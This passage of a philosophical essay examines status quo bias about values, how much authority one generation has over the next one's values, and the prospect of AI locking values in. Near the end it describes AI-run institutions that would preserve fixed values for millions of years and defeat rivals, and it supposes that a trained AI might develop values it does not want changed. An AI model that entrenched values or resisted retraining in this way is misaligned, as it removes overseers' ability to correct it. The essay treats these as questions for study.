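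A study of electricity customers in California found the same pattern in people's real circumstances. One group had a much more reliable supply than the other, and researchers asked both to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. Of those with the reliable supply, 60.2 percent chose what they already had, and 5.7 percent chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Of those with the unreliable supply, 58.3 percent chose to keep it, and only 5.8 percent chose the reliable one.

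Part of the explanation seems to be that people mind losses more than they welcome gains of the same size. In one experiment, people chose between two programmes for fighting a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everybody. Given this description, 72 percent chose the first programme, but 78 percent chose the gamble when the same programmes were described by how many would die. Our view of the Descendants could be affected in the same way, since we describe their world as one that has lost friendship. We could instead imagine starting in their world, without friendship, and being offered it in exchange for some of their output. Anyone who would refuse has reason to ask how much of her dismay comes from describing the change as a loss.

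Bostrom and Ord don't think every preference for what we have is a mistake. The students may have grown fond of their mugs, and it isn't irrational to keep a mug you are fond of. But Bostrom and Ord think an ethical judgment has to do more than report what the judge likes. If the woman says only that she loves friendship, she may be like the students, but if she says that a future without friendship would be worse, they would want to know whether she is judging that future fairly.

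### The reversal test

Their test applies when someone thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would have bad consequences overall. If she thinks that changing it in the opposite direction would also be bad, she should explain why neither change could improve matters. If she can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

The reasoning is that a quantity with many possible settings usually has few best ones. A hiker dropped at random in hilly country will rarely land on a summit, so we should want evidence if she says that every direction leads downhill. Bostrom and Ord's main example is human intelligence. Many people think it would be bad to raise everyone's intelligence, even by safe methods, and nearly all of them think it would be bad to lower it. It would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had left us with exactly the right amount.

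Bostrom and Ord consider four ways to answer the challenge:

- *Evolutionary adaptation.* The ratio of heart size to body size is probably close to its best value because selection would have removed worse ones. But our circumstances have changed, and a sweet tooth that helped our ancestors now harms many people.
- *Transition costs.* The metric system may be better than American units, and switching may still cost more than it is worth.
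- *Risk.* If the possible losses from a change are much larger than the possible gains, it may be wise to leave things alone.
- *Person-affecting ethics.* On some views, we should benefit only people who exist or will exist whatever we do. We might then have no reason to create cleverer people, or to turn ourselves into people so different that we would no longer be the ones who benefit.

They argue that none of these is enough to defend the present level of intelligence. But the test doesn't always support change. Making everyone four inches taller would mean replacing clothes, vehicles and buildings for no obvious benefit, so the transition costs would be a good reason to stay as we are.

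### Turning the dial on autonomy

We can apply the same test to a value. Suppose we could measure the weight people give to personal autonomy on a scale from 0 to 100, and that the Ancestors are at 20 and we are at 70. At 95, hardly anyone would let a parent's illness interfere with their plans, and most of us would call that selfish. At 40, parents could veto their children's marriages, and most of us would find that oppressive. Since we think both changes would be bad, we have to explain why 70 happens to be best.

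The four defences help only a little. Janhonen, in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, suggests that our inclination toward the status quo probably has some lasting adaptive value. But if Hanson is right, norms have recently changed too fast for selection to test them, so this defence supports the Ancestors' 20 better than our 70. It is painful to grow old among people who find your deepest commitments absurd, but slow change reduces such transition costs. The person-affecting defence may justify protecting adults from having their own values replaced, but it gives us no obvious reason to pass those values on to people who don't exist yet.

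Risk is a better reason to favour our present values than our present level of intelligence. If a new tax goes badly, people notice and can repeal it. If people stopped caring about autonomy, they might not want it back, so nobody might be left to correct the mistake. Bostrom and Ord would reply that change can also bring good surprises. They imagine a tribe of Australopithecus, apelike relatives of early humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, humour or music. This is a good reason to leave room for new values, though we count music as a gain because we enjoy it.

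A much simpler explanation of why 70 is best doesn't depend on any of these defences. If a society must choose one of three marriage customs, we can score each for how much autonomy and how much family loyalty it allows, then weight the scores. If autonomy gets a weight of 70 out of 100, family loyalty gets 30, so a custom with 8 for autonomy and 6 for loyalty scores 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 = 7.4.

| Weight on autonomy | Family chooses (autonomy 1, loyalty 9) | Couple choose, with parents' blessing (8, 6) | Couple choose alone (9, 1) |
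|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | **7.4** | 6.4 | 2.6 |
| 70 | 3.4 | **7.4** | 6.6 |
| 95 | 1.4 | 7.9 | **8.6** |

A society at 20 on concern for autonomy will let families choose, and one at 95 will let couples choose alone. We are at 70, and we score the first custom 3.4, the second 6.6 and our own 7.4. So we conclude that either more or less concern for autonomy would be worse. But people at 20 and 95 also prefer their own custom. This would happen with any scores, because each society picks the option that its own standard ranks highest, and no other society's choice can do better by that standard.

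So when we vary the very standard we judge by, no setting will ever look better than our own, and we can't learn from this whether we are biased. By contrast, we judge changes in intelligence by things like how many diseases people cure and how well their lives go, and that standard stays the same when intelligence changes. It would therefore be a coincidence if our present intelligence were best. In the case of autonomy there is no coincidence to explain, just as there would be none in everyone being exactly one unit tall if each person measured height in units of her own body.

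Bostrom and Ord say their test applies in principle to any proposed change in a continuous quantity. Clarke (2016) argues that it is useful in fewer circumstances than they recognize and that they overlook one way of meeting its burden of proof. The test clearly doesn't help with final values, at least if a person has no doubts about them.

Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, gives an example that supports judging by our present attitudes. He asks whether it would be better for him to be a great basketball player or a decent philosopher. To be a great player, he would need far more athletic ambition and much less love of philosophy than he has. He thinks his actual attitudes can legitimately affect which life would be better for him, and doesn't see why he should have to judge from a point of view that isn't his. But people can adapt their preferences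 to terrible conditions, and Nebel doesn't accept that a woman who has come to prefer being dominated by her husband is better off that way. He says she has reasons to object to domination whatever she prefers. We can therefore judge by our present attitudes without assuming they are beyond criticism.

### Where the test still works

The test works normally on instrumental values, because we can judge them by the ends they serve. Suppose a father values independence in his children only because he thinks it makes them happy. He can ask whether they would be happier with a bit more or a bit less of it. If he says no to both, we can fairly ask how he happened to find the ideal amount, especially if it is also the amount his neighbours favour.

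Even a final value can have side effects that its holder regrets. A mother who worries constantly about her son's safety may be making him timid. By her own standard, which includes his wellbeing, it might be better if she cared a little less about his safety. The proof about marriage customs doesn't cover this case, because it assumed that people's values affect the world only by guiding their choices, and her worrying affects her son apart from any choice she makes.

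The test is also useful to someone who already doubts her values. She may suspect that she gives autonomy the wrong weight, just as she can suspect that she cares too little about animals. It would then be odd for her to insist that 70 is exactly right. If she doesn't know whether the right weight is 60 or 80, 70 can still be her best guess, but she can't consistently claim that a small change in either direction would clearly be worse. Her doubts therefore weaken the case for keeping present values in every detail more than they weaken her objection to a future at 5. Bostrom and Ord say that the test is less conclusive for very large changes.

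Finally, the test can reveal whether someone would defend whatever the status quo happened to be. Nebel suggests asking whether a person would still prefer an outcome if she learned that it wasn't the status quo. Researchers could adapt the investment experiment to do this. They could describe two societies that give different weights to autonomy, and tell half of the participants that the first is how most people live now and the other half that the second is. If each society were more popular when it was described as the current one, that would be evidence of status quo bias about values. If a participant would choose the same society under either description, her preference doesn't depend on which one is current, although it may still come from her upbringing.

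### Poison in the water

Bostrom and Ord's second test is the double reversal test. A chemical that will cause mild brain damage gets into the water supply, and nobody can remove it. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that would permanently raise everyone's intelligence by just enough to compensate. Surely we should use it. Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear. If we do nothing, we will become cleverer than we ever were, because the therapy will still be working. Bostrom and Ord ask whether we should then poison the water to keep our intelligence where it is.

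Poisoning the water would be absurd. But leaving it alone has the same result as using the therapy when there had never been any poison. So if we shouldn't poison the water, we have a strong reason to think the therapy would have been good all along. The case also accounts for the four defences, because anyone who considers risk and transition costs still won't want the poison.

Now suppose a foreign broadcaster's programmes are about to lower the weight we give to autonomy from 70 to 50, and we introduce a school course that raises it by 20 to cancel the effect. Years later the broadcaster closes down, and the weight will rise to 90 if we keep the course. It isn't absurd to end the course. By our standard, 90 would be worse than 70, so it makes sense to prevent the rise as well as the fall. Bostrom and Ord accept the same pattern for height, where we might give people a growth hormone to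 prevent them from becoming shorter and stop when it was no longer needed.

Someone who would rather keep the course doesn't think that giving autonomy more weight would be worse, unless he merely dislikes the disruption. He should then consider whether we ought to raise its weight now, even without the broadcaster.

Suppose a man strongly opposes a plan to make people care less about friendship. He then learns that phone use is about to have the same effect. We could easily prevent it, but he says we should let it happen. Bostrom and Ord point out that "the status quo" can mean either the present level of something or whatever will happen if nobody intervenes. The man seems to favour the second. If he cared about friendship itself, he would have the same reason to prevent both losses.

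He may also object to planners manipulating people, or fear that protecting friendship would require censorship. We can set these reasons aside by supposing that both influences work in the same way and that we could cancel the second without restricting anyone. If he still refuses to cancel it, it is hard to see how he could be defending friendship. Hanson makes a similar complaint about people who fear strange AIs but not strange human descendants. That complaint doesn't apply to someone who would resist both.

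### Cohen's defence of what already exists

Both tests assume that a thing gains no value by already existing. Cohen (2011) disagrees in *Rescuing conservatism*, where he defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when we could replace it with something better.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate Cohen's view with a story about Michelangelo. He has carved his David from an extremely rare material, and realizes that he could have used it for an even more beautiful statue of Eve. If he destroys David, he is certain to make the better statue. Cohen would say he shouldn't, because David is valuable as a particular thing, and not only for how beautiful it is. Cohen calls this particular value. He also recognizes personal value, which a thing has because of its relation to someone. A bride may keep her wedding dress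 when she could have a finer one, because it is the dress she was married in. Cohen's third idea is that we should accept some things as given.

He thinks justice overrides these reasons, and that a large enough gain in value can too, though we should still regret what we lose.

Nebel argues that if Cohen is right, it can be fully rational to prefer the status quo. His example is the biblical Job, whose children die and who later has ten more. However wonderful the new children are, Job has reason to wish he had kept the first ones. The same reasoning can answer the reversal test. If raising and lowering human intelligence would each damage an existing way of life, someone can oppose both without claiming that our present intelligence is ideal. Nebel says this is only a partial defence, since the benefits of greater intelligence might outweigh the damage.

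The defence also works only if what exists is worth keeping. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to make everyone in Britain drive on the right, at no cost and with no accidents. Many people would see no reason to refuse, because driving on the left is the existing arrangement but isn't valuable for its own sake.

### Whether values are covered

Cohen's principle protects valuable things, so it clearly gives us a reason not to break up existing friendships, even to replace them with slightly better ones. But no friendship that exists today will exist in 2526, and the people who might have friends then haven't been born. Pugh and colleagues raise a similar problem about human nature. Particular people exist, but unless "humanity" is also an existing thing, it isn't clear how Cohen's reason could apply to future humans.

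Nebel includes practices and traditions among the things that can have value. This helps because the practice of friendship exists now and could continue for centuries, as a college outlasts its members. Cohen, writing about All Souls College in Oxford, wanted it to keep its identity without staying exactly the same. Pugh and colleagues illustrate the difference: the college can switch from quills to computers without losing its identity, but turning the chapel into a gym would threaten it, and so would a glass tower in the main quad, however slowly it was built. Similarly, friends can switch from letters to messages, and we would still recognize the practice. But if the Descendants kept the word "friend" for someone who helps you to produce more, the practice would be gone.

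A value is also a standard for judging practices, though, and it is less clear that we should cherish a standard as we cherish a college. Nebel says only that we perhaps have some reason to accept our values as given, and that this attitude can become excessive. Cohen seems willing to go further. He said he wouldn't want to eliminate all of our bad features, such as envy, partly because they are part of what makes us the particular creatures we cherish. But if the principle protects our faults too, it can't help us tell which of our values are worth keeping.

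Cohen's principle also protects old values better than new ones, if Pugh and colleagues are right about why it has force. They change the story so that Michelangelo has just finished Eve and wants to destroy her to make something better. This bothers us much less than destroying David, which people have admired for centuries, so Pugh and colleagues conclude that shared history matters more than existence alone. Friendship has a very long history, but the preference for independent children in the Middletown surveys is recent, and the piety it helped to replace was far older. On this reading of the principle, the Ancestors had a stronger complaint against us than we would have against people who wanted to change our attitude to autonomy.

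Other critics question whether the principle is needed. *Against Conservatism About Value* calls it a direct theoretical expression of status quo bias. If people would find the principle attractive whether or not it was true, its attractiveness is weak evidence for it, though that doesn't show it is false. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that people who judge actions only by their results can explain many of Cohen's cases, because a thing's historical significance can be part of its value. David would then be worth more than Eve, and we wouldn't need a special rule in favour of existing things. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2022) agrees that Cohen's own cases don't support his principle over ordinary theories of value, but offers a new case that it says does support the principle for people who share his conservative attitude. *Warrants to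 conserve* (2021) argues that some of a thing's own properties directly justify conserving it, so we can explain why we should conserve it without defending status quo bias.

On any of these accounts, Cohen's reason matters most when the future way of life would be about as good as ours. Someone who thinks the Descendants' world would be much worse already has a reason to object, and someone who thinks it would be much better should probably accept it with some regret. But if the Descendants had a practice of their own that was just as good as friendship, someone today could admit this, and agree that they would be right to love it, and still have a reason to want friendship to continue.

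Nebel warns that we are likely to give such reasons too much weight and to use them as excuses, especially when the status quo harms people. Ancient Egypt had both slavery and the pyramids, and he thinks ending injustice usually matters more than preserving what is valuable. A grandmother who mourns the old marriage customs may be right that something fine has gone, but her granddaughter can agree and still refuse to marry the man the family has chosen.

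## What authority does one generation have over the next one's values?

Whether the grandmother may make her granddaughter follow the old marriage customs depends on what authority she has over her. The best-known arguments about authority over later generations date from the French Revolution and concern debts and constitutions.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

In September 1789 Thomas Jefferson was the American minister in Paris, where the National Assembly was drafting a constitution. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, he asks whether one generation has a right to bind another. He thinks it doesn't, because "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Someone who holds land in usufruct may use it and keep what it produces, but he can't use it up or control it after his death.

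Jefferson starts with an imaginary generation whose members all turn 21 on the same day and die 34 years later. At 21 they could take on a debt for 34 years, but at 54 for only one year, since any longer debt would fall on people who never agreed to it. In real populations people are born and die every day, so he bases a different calculation on the naturalist Buffon's table of the ages at which 23,994 people died.

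1. Suppose 23,994 people are born every year and die at the ages in the table. The population then stays at 617,703, of whom 348,417 are over 21.
2. A majority of the adults alive at one time can decide for the whole society.
3. Their decision loses its authority once most of them are dead.
4. By the table, half of them die within 18 years and 8 months, which Jefferson rounds to 19 years.

About half of the voters 19 years after a decision had no say in it, because young adults have replaced the voters who died. Jefferson concludes that debts, laws and constitutions should all lapse then.

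Jefferson imagines that Louis XV's generation borrowed money on the condition that France would pay nothing for 19 years and then 12⅝ percent a year forever. (A lender would need roughly this rate to earn 5 percent, because 5 percent interest compounded for 19 years multiplies a debt by about 2.53, and 5 percent of that is 12.6 percent of the original loan.) The borrowers could have spent everything on food and drink and left the debt to their successors. He thinks the successors would owe nothing.

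Jefferson argues that the freedom to repeal laws they dislike would be enough for later people only if majorities could always get their way. In practice, representation is unequal, factions capture assemblies and bribery corrupts them. A bad law is therefore easier to get rid of if it expires unless renewed than if it must be repealed.

### Replies from Madison, Paine and Burke

Madison, one of the main designers of the United States Constitution, replied to Jefferson in February 1790. In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, he accepts that the living have a title to the earth in its natural state, but he thinks they owe something in return for the improvements the dead made to it. Some debts also pay for things that later people need, such as defeating an invader. He would let one generation pass on burdens as long as they don't exceed the benefits it passes on. He also expects Jefferson's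 scheme, under which laws would lapse, to work badly, because most property rights would lapse too and people would fight over the renewal.

Madison's other argument is about consent. Jefferson relies on majority rule, but Madison doesn't think a majority has a natural right to bind a minority. People have to agree to majority rule, and nobody asks new adults whether they do. If silence can't count as agreement, an earlier majority has no authority over someone who turns 21 today, and Jefferson's scheme fails before the 19 years are up.

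Paine, in *The Rights of Man*, also counts silence as consent, but only if people could have spoken up. He thinks old laws stay in force because the living could repeal them and don't. If a law is declared unrepealable, the living can't consent to it by leaving it in place. Paine calls governing from beyond the grave "the most ridiculous and insolent of all tyrannies". His target was Parliament's promise to William and Mary that the English people and their posterity would obey them forever, which Edmund Burke had cited against people who claimed a right to choose their governors.

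In *Reflections on the Revolution in France*, Burke describes the state as a partnership in science, art and virtue that includes the dead and the unborn, because its aims take many generations to achieve. Cologne began its cathedral in 1248 and finished it in 1880, and the later builders followed a medieval drawing of the west front. If each generation had started again with its own design, the cathedral would never have been finished. *A Partnership for the Ages* (2022) defends a modern version of Burke's idea, in which we are obliged to leave the world a decent place and to respect the legacy of the past.

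Burke gives us a reason to hope that the Descendants will continue what we began, and gives them a reason to listen to us. But partners don't normally get to choose each other's aims. Madison's argument about improvements also has limits when applied to values. The Descendants would owe most of their knowledge to us, as we owe much of ours to the Ancestors. But being fed by her parents doesn't oblige a daughter to keep their religion, since she was in no position to refuse the food.

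### The dead hand in property law

Lawyers call the control that past owners keep over property the "dead hand". An English landowner could once leave land in "fee tail", so that it had to pass down his family line and no heir could sell it outright. Cronan (2023), in *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus*, describes how heirs escaped through the "common recovery", a collusive lawsuit that turned the land back into ordinary property. The judges knew the suits were collusive and allowed them.

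Later judges developed the Rule Against Perpetuities. Roughly, it cancels a gift if the recipient might still be unknown 21 years after the death of everyone who was alive when the gift was made. If a newborn at the time lives to 90, the giver can control the property for about 111 years, or nearly six of Jefferson's 19-year terms.

Dukeminier's *The Rise of the Perpetual Trust* says that the rule against perpetuities was the main limit on the control of property by the dead for more than two centuries, but that at least seventeen American jurisdictions have now abolished it for trusts that can last forever or nearly so. The main cause was a federal tax on wealth that skips a generation. McCouch's later article, *Who Killed the Rule Against Perpetuities?*, reports that more than half the states have abolished or substantially weakened the rule. So American law has been giving the dead more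 power over property.

Owners sometimes use this power to influence values. In 1974 an Ohio court upheld the will of David Shapira, who left his son a share of the estate only if the son married a Jewish woman within seven years. An Ancestor who leaves the land only to grandchildren who keep the rites does much the same. But Shapira's son could still marry anyone he liked if he gave up his share, and he could challenge the condition in court as unfair.

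Jefferson's and Paine's remedies both depend on later people having wishes of their own. If the Ancestors had found a way to make every child pious, each new generation would have voted for their laws again even if the laws lapsed after 19 years. Paine would have had to count this as consent. So neither remedy prevents one generation from controlling the next one's values.

### Lewis's conditioners

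C. S. Lewis, the literary scholar and novelist, described this danger in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). Smilde summarizes the book in *C. S. Lewis*. Its argument about future generations is roughly as follows.

1. What we call humanity's power over nature is always a power that some people have over others. Those who have aircraft can bomb those below.
2. Earlier people can shape later ones, but later people can't shape earlier ones.
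3. If one age learned to give its descendants whatever values it liked, it would rule every later age, however powerful their machines were.
4. Within that age, a few people would do the choosing. Lewis calls them the Conditioners.
5. The Conditioners would decide what sense of duty other people should have, so duty couldn't guide their own decision. They would have only their impulses to follow.

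Lewis believed in an objective moral order, which he called the Tao. He imagines a Roman father who teaches his son that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. For Lewis, a father who believes this is like an old bird teaching a young one to fly. A father who only finds it useful for his son to believe it is more like a poultry-keeper, who shapes birds for purposes they know nothing about.

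In *On the abolition of man*, Carlsmith takes the first four steps seriously. He thinks AI could put some people now alive in nearly this position, and that even a worldwide democratic vote would involve very few people compared with the number it affected. But he rejects the last step. Conditioners who could make everyone love cruelty might refuse because they care about the victims. Lewis would say that they are then judging their values by those same values. Carlsmith sees no confusion in this, since people use their present values to judge which future values to bring about, as Gandhi does with the murder pill.

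He also points out that even if all influence would be tyranny without an objective morality, it wouldn't follow that an objective morality exists. If one did exist, that wouldn't give anyone permission to force it on others, since a Christian can be sure of her faith and still oppose the Inquisition. So being right about values isn't enough to give a generation authority over the next one.

Lewis thought that people whose values somebody else had chosen would be less free. Carlsmith imagines creating someone who loves joy and giving him a machine that can make either joy or paperclips. You know he will choose joy, but nobody threatens him, he can think for as long as he likes, and he would make paperclips if he wanted to. Other people's values also have causes, such as upbringing and chance, and we don't usually think these causes enslave them. This reply to Lewis seems right about people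 who can reconsider their values, but it is less convincing if their maker has removed that ability, as the company did when it built Descendants whom no argument for friendship could move.

### Persuading, raising, selecting and altering

Lewis treats a teacher and a Conditioner as using the same power, though they differ in how much of it they have and whether they obey the Tao. But people can influence values through quite different acts, and those acts may have different victims.

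We can only *persuade* someone who already exists and has views of her own. Carlsmith admits that persuasion raises a difficulty for people who don't believe in objective values. If they argue with a paperclip maximizer until it cares about happiness, they can't say that they led it to the moral truth, so their argument may look like one more way of adjusting its mind. He answers that it matters whether the other party agreed to the conversation, understood how it might change them, and could leave. He would let someone try out thought experiments on him, but wouldn't let anyone retrain his brain as engineers retrain an AI. If we meet the Descendants, we can argue for friendship on these terms without wronging anyone.

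*Raising children* is harder because a small child has few settled views to respect. Carlsmith asks whether a parent who teaches a child to share might be overriding a young follower of Ayn Rand, the novelist who praised selfishness. He thinks there may be no fact about what the child would want "at heart". The parent can't avoid the problem by teaching nothing, since the child would then learn from whoever was around. A grown child can fairly complain, though, if her parents left her unable to reconsider what they taught her. Hanson similarly says that we accept teaching children values but are often revolted by children who can no longer question what they were taught.

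Someone who diverts Carlsmith's boulder, and so creates Bill instead of Sally, is *selecting* which people or minds will exist. Sally never exists, so she cannot complain, and Bill has no complaint if he is glad to be alive.

This is a case of Parfit's non-identity problem. In one of his examples, a fourteen-year-old girl has a child and gives him a bad start in life. If she had waited, she could have given a better start to a different child. So the child she has can't say that waiting would have been better for him, provided his life is worth living. Large policies also affect who meets whom and when, and therefore who is born. The French taxpayers whom Jefferson imagined might not have existed if Louis XV's generation had borrowed less.

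But it is hard to believe that the borrowers would have done nothing wrong. Jefferson's explanation is that they spent something that belonged to the next generation, which could be wrong even though it left no particular people worse off than they would otherwise have been. We might similarly say that a mind's judgment about how to live belongs to that mind. The company would then have wronged its Descendants by closing off that judgment, even if they are happy and would never have existed otherwise.

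Creators can go wrong in other ways too. Carlsmith mentions a dictator who fills the future with happy, loyal copies of himself. Even if the copies don't mind, everyone who has to live among them might. Carlsmith adds that creators may owe their creations resources and rights, and may regret a choice that nobody can undo.

*Altering* an existing mind can wrong someone in the most direct way, because she may object. Carlsmith describes a Nazi who is about to kill five children. You have no bullets, only a dart with a drug that would make him permanently kind. Carlsmith thinks you may shoot the dart, because most people accept that you could have shot the man dead. But his values matter only because they are making him kill, so you may not use the dart on a law-abiding neighbour who spends her days stacking paperclips, however odd you find her values.

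By this standard, we couldn't retrain peaceful Descendants to like friendship. The line between selecting and altering is hard to draw in AI training, because engineers adjust the same system again and again. Carlsmith thinks the system might at some point develop values that it doesn't want anyone to change. If it does, and if it can be wronged, further training looks more like the dart than the boulder.

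### Shared law instead of shared values

Hanson thinks we need much less influence over our descendants than most people who worry about AI suppose. In his 2009 post *Prefer Law to Values*, he compares a future of vastly more capable robots to a country where we might retire. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly need the locals to respect their property. If people get what they want by trading, it doesn't matter much what they want. Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* quotes his hope that our "retirement income" would buy a comfortable place from which to watch the robots' world in wonder.

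*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* replies that a mind that wants your good would be far better for you than one that only trades with you. The post asks readers to compare their gains from trading with the world economy to what they would gain if it wanted above all to please them. That is a good reason to want such minds, but it doesn't give us the right to make them.

Carlsmith's more practical objection is that Hanson too readily assumes the law would keep protecting humans once AIs held most of the power to use force. Hanson answers that the AIs would need the same law to keep the peace among themselves. That might be so, but human societies have often protected some people's property while taking other people's.

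Even if the law held, it would protect only owners. The retirees could keep their savings and their friends, but after they died, the law would not require anyone to have friends. Someone who wants friendship to exist in 2526 could set up a trust to promote it, but would then be relying on the law to enforce a dead person's wishes. So Hanson's proposal deals well with the fear that our descendants will rob or kill us, but hardly at all with the fear that they will stop caring about what we love.

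Political totalitarians use detailed control of institutions to prevent political change. In a 2012 comment on Muehlhauser and Salamon's paper, Hanson calls people "value totalitarians" if they want central powers to prevent unwanted value change through "thorough and detailed control of everything value-related". He says that making AI safe in the way the paper proposes would require every team to use approved values, or the first successful team to stop all the others. He would rather not go that far, because he doubts that it is feasible and fears the concentration of power it would take. Still, he admits that value totalitarianism deserves to be among the options.

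The label fits a plan to fix values in detail better than it fits a minimum such as "don't kill people", which ordinary law also enforces. The person who reposted the comment doubted that Muehlhauser and Salamon would accept his description of their position.

### Keeping the question open

Toby Ord and William MacAskill worry about lock-in because the people who lock in their values may be wrong, a reason Hanson could share. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposes that humanity should first make itself safe from extinction and other permanent disasters, then take time for a "long reflection" on what kind of future would be best, and only afterwards do anything irreversible.

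MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) uses the example of ancient China, where many schools of thought competed until the state of Qin conquered the other states, imposed its own doctrine and burned its rivals' books. The Qin dynasty collapsed within about fifteen years, but the Han dynasty that followed came to favour Confucianism, which shaped China for two thousand years. Most of us are glad that the Qin could not make their doctrine permanent, so we should presumably be wary of locking in our own values. MacAskill wants a world where different ways of life can exist side by side and people can move toward the better ones.

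He recognizes that such a world would need protection. Somebody has to enforce a ban on locking in values, and the ban itself then becomes permanent. A reader of Carlsmith's essay suggests a minimal version, in which each generation may revoke what the past decided but may not prevent the next generation from doing the same. This is close to what Paine wanted for laws. It still binds people who would prefer to settle things forever, including an Ancestor who thinks that piety is too important to leave open. The justification for refusing her is that the rule restricts her no more than anyone else.

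A long reflection would also have to last while competitors were tempted to go ahead without it. Restraining them might take a government as strong as the one Hanson thought was not worth accepting to stop evolution. And reflection isn't neutral, because participants will mostly consider ideas they can already imagine finding attractive.

### Whether anyone could lock values in

Until now, people who tried to fix the values of later generations have mostly failed. Rulers die, their successors have other ideas, and officials bend the rules. For example, English judges were supposed to enforce the fee tail, which kept land in a family, but they allowed common recoveries, lawsuits that landowners used to escape it.

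Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in "AGI and Lock-in" (2022) that AI as capable as humans could remove these obstacles. They think it would become technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of values and run institutions that pursued them for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. AI officials wouldn't die, and an institution could check them against stored copies to make sure their aims hadn't changed.

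Records could plausibly be preserved for a very long time. Suppose each copy of a rule has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being corrupted in any year. A single copy would last about a thousand years on average. Now suppose there are seven copies that fail independently, and each year someone corrects the faulty ones to match the majority. The rule is then safe unless at least four copies fail in the same year. The chance of that is about 35 × (1/1,000)⁴, or 3.5 in 100 billion, each year, and about 1 in 29,000 over a million years.

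Preserving a text is easier than agreeing on what it means, as the United States Constitution shows. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution could also store the minds that understood its purpose and consult them whenever a new question came up. This assumes that engineers can give AIs the values they intend, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. The institution would also have to be strong enough to defeat any rival. The paper therefore argues that lock-in is possible, not that it will happen. Carlsmith similarly calls the general picture worryingly plausible but far from guaranteed.

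In a 2025 essay in the *Better Futures* series, MacAskill gives further reasons why this century's choices could last. Leaders might live indefinitely, as people or as digital copies, so death would no longer remove their values from power. People might also design their successors and choose what those successors care about. Designing successors needs no world government, and it is how our imagined company made its Descendants.

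### Declining to steer

If we are alarmed by this and leave future values alone, Carlsmith replies, they will be shaped by chance, natural selection and other unplanned forces, and by whoever still tries to influence them. He doesn't see why those people would have a better claim to do this than we have. Natural processes can also have terrible results, such as smallpox. The person who reposted Hanson's comment makes the same point about AI. If one method produces friendly systems and another produces unfriendly ones, choosing either method determines what the systems are like, even if we avoid finding out which is which.

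So abstaining has consequences, but it isn't the same as ruling. A retiring president who names her successor and one who calls an election both affect who governs next. The one who calls an election could have prevented its result by naming someone else, but she has used less power over the citizens because they made the choice.

This defence of abstention works when the people concerned can make the decision themselves. If we don't alter the paperclip stacker, she goes on deciding for herself. It doesn't work for minds that don't exist yet, because they can't decide what they will be like. If we step back, the company that builds them will decide, or the outcome will depend on whatever makes some designs spread faster than others. We may still have good reasons to step back, such as our own ignorance or the danger of giving anyone enough power to interfere, but we can't claim to be leaving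 the decision to the Descendants.

It still matters morally whether friendship vanishes by design or by drift. Carlsmith notes that shaping someone's values on purpose seems more tyrannical than doing it by accident, and that domination requires an agent who dominates as well as one who is dominated. If friendship disappeared through unintended drift, there would be no Conditioner. A person who mainly fears tyranny can therefore prefer drift to even a well-meant plan, though this will be little comfort to someone who mainly fears the loss of friendship.
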